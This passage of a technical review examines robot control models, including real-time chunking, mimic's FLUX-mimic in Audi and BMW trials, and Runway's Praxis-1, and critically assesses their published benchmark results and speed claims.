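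The original VLA tended to approach the port, back off, adjust and try again. The trained policy pushed the plug straight in and, if it caught, kept pushing and wiggled it. No operator had demonstrated the wiggle. For comparison, Xu and colleagues also trained the VLA to imitate the operators' corrections. This version succeeded about as often but gained much less speed, which supports the idea that imitation had limited the robot's speed.

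The record covers only a few seconds of a longer job, with the connector already in the gripper. The operators were also recording training data and had little reason to hurry, so a person trying to be fast might have been quicker. On harder tasks the gain was mostly in reliability. The success rate for driving in a tiny screw rose from 20 to 65 percent, which is still far too low for a factory. *KinetIQ Ascend*, from the robot maker Humanoid, describes a target of 99.9 percent success at human speed or faster, which the company is also pursuing with reinforcement learning.

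Reinforcement learning can also change the pace of the movements without changing the movements themselves. *SpeedTuning* (2026) adds a small trained component that sets the speed of an existing policy, with no new demonstrations.

### Computing the next chunk while the arm moves

A robot can save time without moving faster if it doesn't pause while its computer works out the next movements. In the ordinary set-up that Black and colleagues used as a baseline, a robot running π0.5 executes 25 movements in half a second, then stands still for roughly 90 milliseconds while the model computes the next ones. Removing the pauses would cut each cycle from 590 to 500 milliseconds, so the robot would work 18 percent faster. That is close to the 20 percent the team measured on a robot lighting a match.

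Switching to the new chunk is difficult because the policy computed it from an old image. Suppose the arm is about to pass over an obstacle when the policy starts computing, and the new chunk would take it underneath. By the time the chunk arrives, the arm is already moving up, and switching would jerk it downwards. Averaging the two plans would steer the arm into the obstacle.

Black and colleagues' solution, real-time chunking, treats this like filling in a missing part of a picture. It fixes the movements that the robot will execute during the computation, and the policy has to produce a chunk that begins with them. The method also pulls the new chunk towards the rest of the old plan, but less and less strongly for later movements, so the policy can still respond to the new image.

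The team tested real-time chunking on six two-armed tasks, including making a bed and plugging in network cables, with 480 attempts across all methods. Adding 200 milliseconds of artificial delay did not lower its throughput, while the robot that paused got steadily slower. Two averaging methods made the arms shake so badly that they triggered the safety stop. Real-time chunking also finished tasks sooner even when the team subtracted the pauses from the other robot's time, apparently because smoother movement led to fewer mistakes.

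World action models have more to gain from computing while the robot moves, since predicting video takes longer. *World Action Models in Real Time* (Motubrain Team, 2026) reports a delay of about 0.8 seconds from camera to movement. The robot took 85 seconds to put a bowl of food in a microwave when it paused to compute and 69 seconds when it computed while moving, scoring 96 out of 100 with both methods. When it picked objects off a moving conveyor, computing while moving raised its score from 20 to 96. Each method had only five trials per task, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

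The version that did so well was trained to continue from fixed movements. *React When You Need To* (2026) explains that this training simulates the delay and avoids the extra computation that the original real-time chunking needs at each step. The original version scored only 30 on the conveyor with the Motubrain Team's robot, so its success with π0.5 doesn't carry over to every model.

Overlapping removes the pauses but not the delay. *FASTER* (2026) points out that work on smooth motion often neglects reaction time, the delay between a change in the scene and the robot's response. If someone nudges the bowl just after the camera takes its picture, the Motubrain robot will keep moving smoothly towards the bowl's old position for at least 0.8 seconds.

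### Choosing between speed and accuracy at run time

The remaining way to shorten the delay is to compute less, which usually makes the policy less accurate. Most developers fix this trade-off between speed and accuracy when they train a model, but *Flex-π* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose it.

Flex-π is a world action model that can predict future video, the future 3D shape of the scene, and features that help identify objects, as well as the robot's movements. Training hides a random selection of these extra predictions from the part of the model that produces movements, so that part learns to work with any combination. The user can then skip some or all of them when running the robot, without retraining the model.

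On five simulated tasks with few demonstrations, Flex-π succeeded 40.2 percent of the time when it predicted only movements, which took about 60 milliseconds. Predicting video as well raised this to 60.4 percent, and predicting everything raised it to 63.8 percent but took about 193 milliseconds. The arm moves at the same speed in each case, but the higher success rates require more computing time.

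The slower setting may well give higher throughput. If a robot moves for half a second between computations and pauses during each one, a cycle takes 560 milliseconds in the fast setting and 693 in the slow one. The fast setting then allows about 24 percent more attempts, but the slow one still produces about 28 percent more successes. On easier tasks, the extra predictions add almost nothing. *Flex-π · LIBERO*, the release page for one version of the model, gives success rates on a widely used simulated benchmark of 98.4 percent when the model predicts only movements and 98.5 percent when it predicts everything, so the fast setting has higher throughput there.

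If the robot computes while it moves, the slow setting causes no pauses, but the robot acts on older images. At 30 centimetres per second, the gripper travels 1.8 centimetres during the fast computation and 5.8 centimetres during the slow one.

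## mimic's models, from 2025 to November 2026

mimic robotics, the company behind FLUX-mimic-x, has described several of its models in detail, though apparently not FLUX-mimic-x itself. It grew out of research at the Soft Robotics Lab of ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, and became a separate company in 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026). It makes dexterous hands that fit on conventional robot arms, along with the models that control them. Sacra's *mimic robotics*, a profile on an investor-research site, puts its total funding at just over $20 million, most of it from a round in November 2025. Training a large video model from scratch would be hard on that budget, which is probably one reason mimic builds on other companies' models.

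### From mimic-one to a video backbone

mimic's starting point was mimic-one, from June 2025. Nava and colleagues mounted a new robot hand on a single Franka arm, the same make that PhAIL uses. The hand can move in 16 independent ways, and its motors bend the fingers by pulling on tendons. Wide-angle cameras at the wrist film what the fingers are doing. The model is a diffusion policy that learned from teleoperated demonstrations, and it could correct some of its own mistakes, such as a failed grasp.

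mimic-one had no video model to draw on, so its demonstrations had to teach it how objects move as well as how to move the hand. Six months later, Pai, Achenbach and colleagues (2025), in *mimic-video*, introduced the company's first video-action model to separate those two jobs. They argue that VLAs have the same problem as mimic-one in a milder form. A VLA's backbone may recognise a rubber seal, but a still photograph doesn't show that the seal springs back when a finger lets go, so the policy has to learn that from robot recordings.

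According to Pai and colleagues, a model with a video backbone needs robot data only to learn control, meaning which commands produce the motion that the backbone predicts, so a small amount should be enough.

To test this, the team trained a video-action model and a VLA in the style of π0.5 on different amounts of data from LIBERO, the simulated benchmark on which Flex-π scored over 98 percent. The video-action model needed up to ten times less data. That figure is the best case, and it comes from a simulator, where objects behave more predictably than a real rubber seal. The argument also applies less to VLAs like π0.5 that trained on a great deal of robot data before being fine-tuned, because they have already learned something about how objects move, although in a more expensive way.

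### What FLUX 3 learned from video

In July 2026, mimic and Black Forest Labs announced FLUX-mimic, which uses an early version of FLUX 3 as its backbone. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 x mimic* says that video prediction took over 95 percent of the compute used to train FLUX 3. A model has to get the contact and the weight roughly right to generate a convincing clip of a hand putting down a heavy box. Black Forest Labs argues that a robot can use the same knowledge.

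Robot movements, like sound, take up very little data compared with video. The audio in a 720p video makes up less than 0.5 percent of the tokens, the small units into which the model divides its data. Black Forest Labs therefore expected that FLUX 3 could learn to predict movements without getting permanently worse at video. In a large training run, people's ratings of its videos fell by up to 10 percent after the company added movements, then returned to their old level after 3,500 training steps. One model can therefore do both, but only robot tests can show whether the video knowledge makes a robot better at its job.

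The knowledge also has to be in a form the rest of the policy can use. A video model might represent a box's position only through a complicated combination of thousands of internal values, and a small network trained on a few hours of demonstrations would have difficulty extracting that position.

Black Forest Labs tries to prevent this with a training method called Self-Flow. Suppose the training clip shows someone fitting a seal to a car door. The method adds heavy noise to some of the clip's tokens and light noise to the others, and the model learns to remove it, which is a common way to train a video generator. At the same time, a second copy of the model processes the clip with only light noise throughout. The copy's parameters are a running average of the model's own. From its noisier view, the model also has to predict the copy's features, the internal values that summarise what is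 in the clip. Chisari and colleagues write the combined objective as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pretrain}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{video}} + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{video}}$ is the error in removing the noise, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ is the mismatch between the two sets of features, and $\lambda_{\text{rep}}$ sets how much the mismatch counts. To predict the features of the clearer view, the model has to work out what the noise hides, such as where the edge of the seal runs. That should push it towards features that describe objects instead of individual pixels.

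In Black Forest Labs' experiments, a model trained with Self-Flow learned to predict movements in half as many training steps as one trained without it. The company says that FLUX-mimic combines this gain with the tenfold saving from mimic-video. Halving the training steps saves computer time, but operators may still have to record just as many demonstrations, so the two gains shouldn't be multiplied into a twentyfold saving.

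### From predicted video to movement

FLUX-mimic consists of the video backbone and a smaller network called the action decoder, or action expert. The backbone receives the written instruction and five recent video frames, taken 0.2 seconds apart, and predicts the next eight frames, or 1.6 seconds of video. The decoder receives the robot's current position and produces the chunk of 20 movements, which covers the next 1.3 seconds.

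Video generators remove noise in many passes, while FLUX-mimic makes only one. That pass doesn't complete the video, but it fills the backbone's layers with features that represent how the scene is likely to change. The decoder uses these features instead of a finished video. It has the same number of layers as the backbone, and each of its layers draws on the matching backbone layer.

Stopping after one pass saves a lot of time. If each pass took 80 milliseconds and a finished video took 20 passes, the robot would wait 1.6 seconds for a prediction of the next 1.6 seconds, which would be out of date by the time it was ready. Stopping early also seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Chisari and colleagues cite tests of another model, Fast-WAM, in which removing video prediction from training did more harm than skipping video generation while the robot was running.

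FLUX-mimic learns to predict both video and movements by flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion method that SAIL uses. Training takes a clean target $x$, such as a chunk of recorded movements, and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t = 0$ the mixture is the clean recording, and at $t = 1$ it is pure noise. The network takes the mixture and estimates the velocity $u = \epsilon - x$, which points from the recording towards the noise. When the policy runs, it follows that velocity backwards. Suppose one number in the chunk should be 0.4 and the random starting value is −1.0. The velocity is then −1.4, and subtracting it from −1.0 gives 0.4. In a real run, the network only estimates the velocity, and the estimate changes along the way, so the decoder moves from noise to a usable movement step by step.

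Training draws noisy examples of movements more often than clean ones. With the distribution that Chisari and colleagues use, about 65 percent of the examples are more than half noise.

While the decoder learns to produce movements, the backbone goes on learning to predict the video from the same demonstrations. The training objective adds the two errors:

$$E_{\text{total}} = E_{\text{movement}} + \lambda\,E_{\text{video}}$$

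Chisari and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 1, so both errors count equally. They also tried 0, which turns video prediction off at this stage. The version with video prediction sorted foam parts into a tray in all 20 attempts, while the version without it succeeded in 13 of 20. If both versions were equally good, a gap this large would occur less than 1 percent of the time.

That result is good evidence that continuing to predict video during policy training helps, at least on this task. The reason may be that training on movements alone gradually overwrites what the backbone had learned about how things move. But both versions started from the same pretrained backbone, so the test doesn't measure how much the earlier video pretraining helped.

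### Three kinds of training data

FLUX-mimic was trained on general video, industrial video and teleoperated demonstrations. General video is by far the largest part. Black Forest Labs reports tens of millions of hours of it, while the preprint reports millions. Both also report hundreds of thousands of hours of video showing people and robots handling objects.

mimic's own industrial recordings add up to 295.8 hours. To choose what to record, the team looked at work that people still do by hand in car factories and found about 40 candidate tasks. It then dropped those that were unsuitable for the robots, for instance because the parts were too heavy or too far away. The final collection covers 31 tasks.

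People teleoperated robots for 20 of these tasks. For the other 11, the team has only video of people doing the work with their own hands. These workers wore gloves with a camera at each wrist and a third camera on the torso, which gave roughly the same three views that the robots have. The wearable cameras captured 76.8 hours of footage in 15,119 recordings, some of which show tasks that were also teleoperated.

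Recording wearable footage doesn't require a robot, but the footage contains no robot commands. It can therefore train the backbone to predict video, but can't teach the decoder which movements to make. The backbone's pretraining used all 295.8 hours as plain video.

The team then trained a separate policy for each type of robot, using teleoperated demonstrations of the tasks it wanted to test, this time with the recorded commands. It set the backbone's learning rate to a third of the decoder's.

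The July announcement describes a stricter test of the backbone, in which FLUX 3 stayed frozen and only the decoder was trained. The decoder still did better than earlier VLAs, according to Black Forest Labs, and VLAs fail when their own backbones are frozen. This supports the claim that FLUX 3's features are easy to use. Training both parts together worked better still, and the BMW study used that method.

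### How fast FLUX-mimic reacts

The backbone takes up most of FLUX-mimic's computing time. On one RTX 5090, a high-end NVIDIA desktop graphics card, it turns camera images into features in less than 80 milliseconds. Black Forest Labs attributes this speed partly to Self-Flow. A backbone with better features can reach the same quality with fewer layers, and the number of layers largely determines the delay.

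The whole robot system has a reaction time of 101 milliseconds, which leaves a little over 20 milliseconds for everything else, including the cameras, decoder and communication with the motors. A person typically takes 200 to 250 milliseconds to respond to something they see, and a teleoperator also has to cope with the equipment's delay. The world action model that the Motubrain Team tested took about 800 milliseconds.

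The robot may still take longer than 101 milliseconds to respond to some changes. In the BMW study it switched to a new chunk only about every half second, so its response would come anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6 seconds after a change. mimic's factory system may switch more often.

Black Forest Labs also says that FLUX-mimic recovers from failures by itself, for example by retrying a missed grasp and then finishing the task. The company argues that demonstrations can't cover every way a task can go wrong, so the ability must come from what the backbone has learned about the world. That may be part of it, but mimic-one also corrected its mistakes, without a video backbone. A simpler explanation for both models is that the scene after a missed grasp, with the part still lying there and the hand empty, looks much like the start of an ordinary attempt, so the policy reaches for the part again.

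### Audi: tested, and deployed to an unknown extent

The July announcement presented the carmaker Audi as FLUX-mimic's main industrial user. The robots place parts in trays, fit electronic control units into tight fixtures, assemble components and handle soft materials such as seals and cables. Conventional robots work poorly with soft parts, which change shape when gripped. Premium cars also come in so many variants that reprogramming a robot for each one often costs more than it saves. All About Industries' *ETH Spin-Off Brings AI-Assisted Fine Motor Skills to Audi Production*, which is based on a press release, includes a picture of the robots working on car doors.

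Published accounts differ on whether Audi is only testing FLUX-mimic or already using it. In Black Forest Labs' announcement, Christoph Schneider of the Audi Production Lab says that Audi "has been testing and deploying FLUX-mimic" and that the robots have done work with soft parts that conventional robots could not. Salivio's *Mimic Robotics launches FLUX-mimic with Audi tests* (2026) also describes the model as both tested and deployed. All About Industries says it is already in use at Audi. Air Street Press' *FLUX 3*, from an investor's newsletter, says only that the model is being tested at the Production Lab.

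An Audi employee confirms the testing by name, so that claim is well supported. "Deployed" could mean anything from one robot on a trial shift to a permanent place on the line. The announcement doesn't give the number of robots, the parts they handle per hour or how often someone has to help them, so it doesn't show that FLUX-mimic does a worker's job at a useful speed. Schneider's remark that the technology "can have a major impact" is about what it might do later.

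### The BMW study

The study with BMW is much more informative because it reports how often the robots failed. Chisari and colleagues posted it as a preprint on 11 November 2026 and revised it on 17 November. Five of the 26 authors work at BMW and the rest at mimic. This study was not run on a production line either. The robots handled real car parts, but in a test cell with uniform lighting and a plain background.

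There were three operations besides mounting the control unit on its bracket. In one, the robot had to insert a control unit into a rigid fixture. In another, it had to pick foam strut covers out of a bin and line them up in a narrow row with the yellow side down. In the last, it had to run a cable along a door panel and press it into three clips. The starting positions varied in a fixed way, and every policy had the same number of attempts from each.

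The team compared FLUX-mimic with π0.5, which it fine-tuned on the same tasks, and with small policies trained from demonstrations of one task each. The small policies had a pretrained network for processing images but no earlier training on video or robot data. These are the success rates on two Franka arms with dexterous hands:

| Operation | FLUX-mimic | Single-task policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
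| Mount control unit on bracket | 85% | 50% | 0% |
| Insert control unit into fixture | 85% | 35% | 30% |
| Line up foam strut covers | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| Clip cable to door panel | 61% | 56% | 6% |
| Average | 82.8% | 52.6% | 27.6% |

Over all four operations, FLUX-mimic succeeded in 65 of 78 attempts, the single-task policies in 41 and π0.5 in 22. These differences are too large to be luck, except on the cable, where FLUX-mimic succeeded 11 times out of 18 and the single-task policy 10 times. A robot that succeeds in 20 of 20 attempts could easily have a true success rate of 90 percent, so the 100 percent for strut covers does not establish perfect reliability. When the team trained FLUX-mimic on this task alone, it failed 3 times in 40.

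FLUX-mimic had no overall lead over π0.5 on the second robot, a pair of Trossen arms with two-finger grippers. The team tested only the two control-unit operations there, and each model succeeded in 24 of 40 attempts. FLUX-mimic was slightly better at the fixture and π0.5 at the bracket. π0.5 had trained mostly on robots with such grippers. For the dexterous hands, the team had to replace the part of π0.5 that outputs movements and train the replacement from scratch. Much of FLUX-mimic's lead on the Franka arms may therefore come from π0.5's unfamiliarity with the hands rather than from any general advantage of video over images and text.

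The single-task policies are a better comparison in this respect, since they had no prior training on other robots to override. FLUX-mimic beat them by 30 percentage points on average. That is a strong result for pretraining on video, though FLUX-mimic is also much larger and was trained on all four operations together.

### What two hours of demonstrations bought

mimic's commercial case depends on needing few demonstrations, so the team also varied their number. It trained each kind of policy on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours of strut-cover demonstrations and gave each resulting policy 40 attempts. After one hour, FLUX-mimic succeeded 45 percent of the time, the single-task policy 7.5 percent and π0.5 2.5 percent. After two hours, FLUX-mimic succeeded in 31 of 40 attempts, or 77.5 percent. Two hours is about 370 demonstrations, if they were as long as the average teleoperated recording.

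FLUX-mimic reached 95 percent with eight hours of data and did not improve with more. With all 32 hours, the single-task policy reached 70 percent and π0.5 reached 82.5 percent. Chisari and colleagues conclude that FLUX-mimic does better with a quarter of the data. This is convincing for the single-task policy, but the difference from π0.5 is 38 successes against 33, which could be chance. FLUX-mimic's advantage is clearest with one hour of data, where the gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

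The two-hour figure comes from only 40 attempts, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 62 to 88 percent. The true failure rate could be anywhere from one attempt in eight to more than one in three, and even one failure in eight would keep an operator busy. MoveTheNeedle.news similarly says that each failure with the cable might require someone to step in.

The more serious qualification is that the backbone's pretraining included video of all the benchmark tasks, while the hours in this experiment count only the demonstrations used to train the policy. The policy with two hours of demonstrations used a backbone that had already trained on video from the full 32 hours, showing the same robot with the same foam covers. Operators had to record all 32 hours by teleoperation. The experiment shows that FLUX-mimic needs few recorded commands once it has plenty of video of the task,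 but not that a factory could introduce a new task with two hours of an operator's time.

Wearable cameras might close that gap. If 30 hours of workers' footage could replace 30 hours of teleoperated video, two hours at the controls might really be enough, and the footage would cost almost nothing extra because the workers are doing the job anyway. But Chisari and colleagues didn't compare models trained with and without the wearable footage, so it's unknown how much those 76.8 hours helped. The study's only comparison of that kind turned video prediction on and off during policy training, and both versions had the wearable footage in their pretraining. It's also unknown how FLUX-mimic would do on a task that was entirely missing from its pretraining.

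### What FLUX-mimic-x is

Neither the July announcement nor the BMW preprint mentions FLUX-mimic-x. As of early December 2026, no public source seems to explain how it differs from FLUX-mimic. It might have a different backbone or more training data, or be much the same model with faster execution. The open model that Positronic tested in September, described in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), has 7 billion parameters and also derives from FLUX 3.

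The missing description matters most for speed, because little in the published account of FLUX-mimic would make a robot faster than a teleoperator. Chisari and colleagues trained it to imitate demonstrations at their recorded pace. They used real-time chunking, which removes the pauses for computing, but they describe no reinforcement learning and no sped-up demonstrations. The model predicts 15 commands per second, and the Franka arms receive 30. The software apparently fills in the extra commands between the predicted ones, so the arms cover the same distance in the same time rather than moving at double speed.

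The study also reports no task times, throughput or teleoperator baseline, so it cannot show whether FLUX-mimic was already faster than its operators.

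## Runway's Praxis-1, September to November 2026

Runway, a New York company founded in 2018, is best known for software that generates video clips. It had no robots when it entered robotics, unlike mimic, which already had robot hands but needed a video model. Praxis-1 uses the same kind of video training as Runway's earlier software to produce commands for robots. Runway announced it on 30 September 2026 and released it on 11 November.

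### From generated video to robot control

Runway's intermediate step was GWM-1, a world model built on its video generator Gen-4.5 and released in December 2025. A world model predicts how a scene will change, including in response to someone's actions. Developers can therefore test a policy without a robot by giving GWM-1 the movements the policy proposes, from which it generates a video of what would probably happen.

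Runway checked this idea on eight VLAs whose results on real robots were already known. The company collected over 16,000 human ratings of 1,450 simulated runs (Park, *Runway Praxis-1*, 2026). The VLAs' scores in simulation had a correlation of 0.95 with their scores on real robots. With only eight VLAs, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.74 to 0.99, but even the low end is a fairly strong relationship. A model that can predict the results of a robot's movements has probably also learned something about which movements to make.

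By mid-2026 Runway was selling that second ability too. Runway's *Policy Model* describes a cloud service built on GWM-1, which the company adapted to each customer's robot. The customer's program sent a camera image and an instruction, such as to pick up a red cup. It then kept sending new images and the robot's position, and the service returned movements.

Anyone can download Praxis-1, unlike that service. In September, Runway had only promised this. Park noted on 29 October that Runway had still not published the weights, licence or model size, so outsiders had little evidence besides video clips and one chart. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) describes the November release, which includes the weights and the code for running and fine-tuning the model. All of it is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets companies modify the model and use it commercially.

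Runway says it is giving the model away because American leadership in robotics depends on open models. Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026) gives a more commercial reason, which is to win hardware makers' support for the model. The two reasons are compatible, and Runway doesn't make robots, so it needs companies that do to use its model.

### One network for video and movement

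Praxis-1 takes camera images $o$, the robot's state $s$ and a written task $\ell$, such as placing a white mug upside down on a yellow tray. From these it predicts future video $v$ and the robot's actions $a$ together. In the notation of probability, it learns

$$p(v, a \mid o, s, \ell),$$

whereas an ordinary VLA learns only $p(a \mid o, s, \ell)$. The advantage of the first version is that a clip with no robot commands can still teach the model about $v$.

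Predicting the video and the movements together also ties them to each other. If the predicted video shows the mug turning over, the predicted movements have to include a turn of the wrist. The connection is looser in FLUX-mimic, because a small decoder reads the backbone's half-finished prediction and produces the movements separately.

A wrong video prediction may lead to wrong movements. O'Shei (2026), in *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*, doubts whether such models will work reliably when unexpected contact makes the visual prediction wrong. If a mug slips at the edge of the tray, for example, the robot can correct its plan at the next camera image, but only if it detects the slip, and a gripper often hides the place where it happens.

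Runway calls the network a "mixture-of-experts diffusion transformer" with 27 billion parameters. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. This one processes pieces of video and movement instead of words, and generates them by diffusion, which removes noise step by step. In a mixture of experts, parts of the network come in several versions, called experts, and each computation uses only some of them. If half the parameters were used at a time, for example, the model would need roughly as much computing time as one with 13.5 billion parameters, but all 27 billion would normally have to be in memory.

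Memory is a constraint for a model this size. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 55 gigabytes, and NVIDIA lists a total of about 70 gigabytes for Praxis-1. Runway says the model works "out of the box" on hardware from data-centre chips to the Jetson Thor, a computer small enough to fit on the robot. Runway also lists the RTX 5090, the desktop card that runs FLUX-mimic, but that card has only 32 gigabytes. To fit, Praxis-1 presumably has to store its parameters less precisely or move some of them in and out of memory, and either could make it less accurate or slower.

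Runway did not say in either announcement how long Praxis-1 takes to compute its next movements, but its videos give a small clue about how fast the robots work. The November clips play at normal speed, but in September Runway showed two partner companies' robots at double speed.

### From general video to a particular robot

Training starts with large amounts of general video. According to Le Fil Robotique, most of it is third-person footage rather than teleoperated demonstrations.

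A developer then fine-tunes the model on demonstrations from their own robot. Runway supports two ways of doing this. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters, which takes a lot of memory and computing. The cheaper way is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves each large table of parameters $W$ as it is and adds a correction made from two thin tables, $B$ and $A$:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. If $B$ has 5,000 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 5,000 columns, they contain 160,000 numbers in total, so training them changes less than 1 percent as many numbers as training $W$ would. This reduces the computing needed for training but not the number of demonstrations.

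To show that Praxis-1 transfers to unfamiliar robots, Runway fine-tuned it for a robot that was not in its training data, the one Google used with RT-1, one of the first large robot policies. On the simulated benchmark SimplerEnv, Praxis-1 succeeded 80.0 percent of the time, compared with 52.4 percent for the original RT-1 policy. This is good evidence that Praxis-1 can adapt to a new robot, but because RT-1 dates from 2022, it is weak evidence that Praxis-1 adapts better than its current rivals.

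### Web video against robot video

The September announcement relies on one experiment. Runway pretrained models on 10, 100 or 1,000 hours of video, using ordinary web video for one set of models and video of teleoperated robots for the other. It then fine-tuned the models and measured how far from the target the robot put an object down.

| Pretraining video | 10 hours | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
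| Web video | about 18.2 cm | 16.1 cm |
| Teleoperated robot video | about 18.6 cm | 16.0 cm |

Park read the 10-hour values off the chart, and Runway gives the others as numbers. Runway concludes that policies improve with more video and that web video is as good as robot video for pretraining. If the second conclusion is right, it would suggest that cheap footage can replace the teleoperated video in FLUX-mimic's pretraining, a question the BMW study left open.

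The experiment is too small to settle either point. Each web-video average comes from 93 evaluation pairs and has a standard error of about 1.1 centimetres. Treating the two averages as independent, the standard error of the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{1.1^2 + 1.1^2} \approx 1.6\ \text{cm}.$$

With a hundred times more web video, the result improved by 2.1 centimetres. If the extra video made no difference, a change that large would still occur by chance about one time in six.

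The same arithmetic weakens the comparison between web video and robot video. Their final results were only a millimetre apart, but if the measurements for robot video are about as noisy as those for web video, the true difference could be around 3 centimetres in either direction. That is more than the improvement from a hundredfold increase in either kind of data, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Runway might get a more precise answer by comparing the models case by case on the same 93 pairs.

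The errors are also large in absolute terms. A robot that misses by 16 centimetres would put a mug down well outside a coaster. The finished Praxis-1 is presumably more accurate, since it trained on far more video, but more video of this kind might not be enough by itself. The web-video error fell by about 1 centimetre for each tenfold increase in hours. At that rate, it would still be about 13 centimetres after a million hours. Park also points out that the announcement doesn't identify the robot or the task, or include the amount of robot data used for fine-tuning, so it's hard to know what a good score would have been.

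### RoboLab-120

RoboLab-120 is a better test of the finished model. Yang, Dagli and colleagues created this simulated benchmark at NVIDIA to compare general-purpose policies (*RoboLab*, 2026). It consists of 120 tabletop tasks, mostly picking things up and putting them somewhere. The simulator gives the policy a view of the scene and a written instruction, and the policy controls a simulated arm. Software then checks the result by combining simple conditions, such as whether the mug is upside down and whether it is on the tray.

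NVIDIA sorts the tasks by the skills they require. Visual tasks depend on recognising an object's colour, size or type, such as picking out the small red cup among several others. Relational tasks involve counting, positions or combinations, such as picking up both the orange and the lime. In procedural tasks, the robot has to stack objects, turn them round or work out how to handle a tool. NVIDIA also rates 64 of the tasks as simple, 39 as moderate and 17 as complex, based on the number of steps and the reasoning involved.

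Praxis-1 succeeded in 555 of 1,200 attempts, or 46.2 percent. FLUX 3 Action reached 42.9 percent, NVIDIA's own Cosmos3 Nano 36.8 percent and π0.5 28.0 percent. Runway's release lists only these four models, and calls Praxis-1 the top-performing world action model on the leaderboard. By NVIDIA's labels that is correct, but four other systems had higher scores. These are selected entries as of 5 December 2026:

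| System | Success rate | Simple tasks | Complex tasks | Average arm speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | 86.0% | 86.8% | 79.1% | 8.1 cm/s |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | 57.1% | 59.4% | 50.6% | 5.5 cm/s |
| Lakeside | 51.0% | 57.6% | 42.4% | 7.1 cm/s |
| BiMind v0.5 | 49.2% | 51.6% | 32.4% | 5.4 cm/s |
| Praxis-1 | 46.2% | 46.9% | 40.0% | 6.7 cm/s |
| FLUX 3 Action | 42.9% | 49.1% | 28.2% | 7.4 cm/s |
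| Cosmos3 Nano | 36.8% | 40.6% | 25.3% | 7.1 cm/s |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 29.7% | 13.5% | 5.4 cm/s |

The top two systems use general language models to control the robot. AMP1's lead is very large, but it also receives depth measurements, which Praxis-1 does not. World action models beat the VLAs with open weights but not BiMind v0.5, a VLA whose weights are closed.

Praxis-1's lead over FLUX 3 Action is 40 successes in 1,200 attempts. If the two were equally good, a gap of that size would occur about one time in ten, so the overall ranking is not quite certain. FLUX 3 Action did slightly better on simple tasks, and Praxis-1 did clearly better on moderate and complex ones. On the complex tasks, Praxis-1 succeeded 68 times out of 170 and FLUX 3 Action 48 times, a difference that is unlikely to be due to luck. Praxis-1 is the larger model, which may help it keep track of tasks with several steps,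 but the two also differ in their training data.

NVIDIA runs the benchmark and competes on it, so it has an interest in the results. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that NVIDIA's staff also run the experiments. eWeek's *Nvidia Cosmos 3 Brings Open Weights to Robotics* reports that Runway and Black Forest Labs are founding members of NVIDIA's Cosmos Coalition. But there is no sign that NVIDIA favours its own models. Its Cosmos3 Nano ranks below both partners' models, and its GR00T N1.6 succeeded only 7.2 percent of the time.

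A lead on RoboLab-120 may shrink or disappear in a factory, because the benchmark tests how well policies generalise and a factory will nearly always fine-tune a policy for the job. GR00T N1.6 succeeded about a quarter as often as π0.5 on RoboLab-120. In PhAIL, after fine-tuning on the bins and items in the test, it moved almost exactly the same share of the items as π0.5.

### FLUX 3 Action: paying for accuracy with time

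FLUX 3 Action, which Black Forest Labs released in September 2026, is Praxis-1's closest rival among open models. It has 7 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as Praxis-1. Black Forest Labs pretrained it on video, images and sound, then trained it on video and movements together, and finally fine-tuned it for a particular robot. Like Praxis-1, it predicts video and movements at the same time.

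Black Forest Labs published what Runway's announcements leave out, the computing time. It measured how long each model needs to plan one second of robot motion on a B200, a data-centre chip:

| Model | Success rate on RoboLab-120 | Computing time per second of motion |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Action, more accurate version | 42.2% | 48 ms |
| FLUX 3 Action, faster version | 37.9% | 15 ms |
| Cosmos3 Nano | 36.8% | 150 ms |
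| π0.5 | 28.0% | 32 ms |

The success rate in the first row is slightly below the leaderboard's 42.9 percent, which is well within the variation between runs.

Both versions of FLUX 3 Action save time through distillation, which trains a model to reproduce its results with fewer computations. World action models often use a technique called guidance, which runs the network twice at each step so that the result follows the instruction more closely. The more accurate version learned to get the same effect from one run. The faster version also cuts the number of noise-removal steps to one. It is about four percentage points less accurate and needs less than a third of the computing time.

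These times make FLUX 3 Action look quicker to react than it is. It plans 2.13 seconds of motion at once, so the more accurate version needs about 100 milliseconds before the robot gets any new movements:

$$2.13 \times 48\ \text{ms} \approx 102\ \text{ms}$$

π0.5 plans one second at a time and needs 32 milliseconds, as does the faster version of FLUX 3 Action. A desktop card or a computer on the robot would take longer than a B200.

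### What a simulated success rate leaves out

This computing time doesn't have to affect a score in simulation, because most simulators pause while the policy computes. A policy that computes for two seconds before every movement can get the same success rate as one that takes a twentieth of a second. On a real robot, the slower policy either pauses the arm or acts on old images.

The success rate also doesn't measure how long each attempt takes, which is true of most tests on real robots. NVIDIA publishes the average speed of the simulated arm. At 6.7 centimetres per second, Praxis-1 would carry an object 30 centimetres in about 4.5 seconds, and π0.5 would need 5.6. But an arm can also have a high average speed while moving back and forth and missing the object. To measure throughput, testers would need to time each task from start to completion, including the time the model spends computing.

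On real hardware, a dropped object may also roll off the table and someone has to fetch it, whereas the simulator resets the scene. NVIDIA says that policies rank in much the same order on RoboLab-120 as on RoboArena, a benchmark that uses real robots. That supports using the leaderboard to choose between models. But similar rankings don't show that a policy with a 46 percent success rate in simulation will have the same rate on a workbench, or how many parts it will handle per hour.

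### Trials on partners' robots

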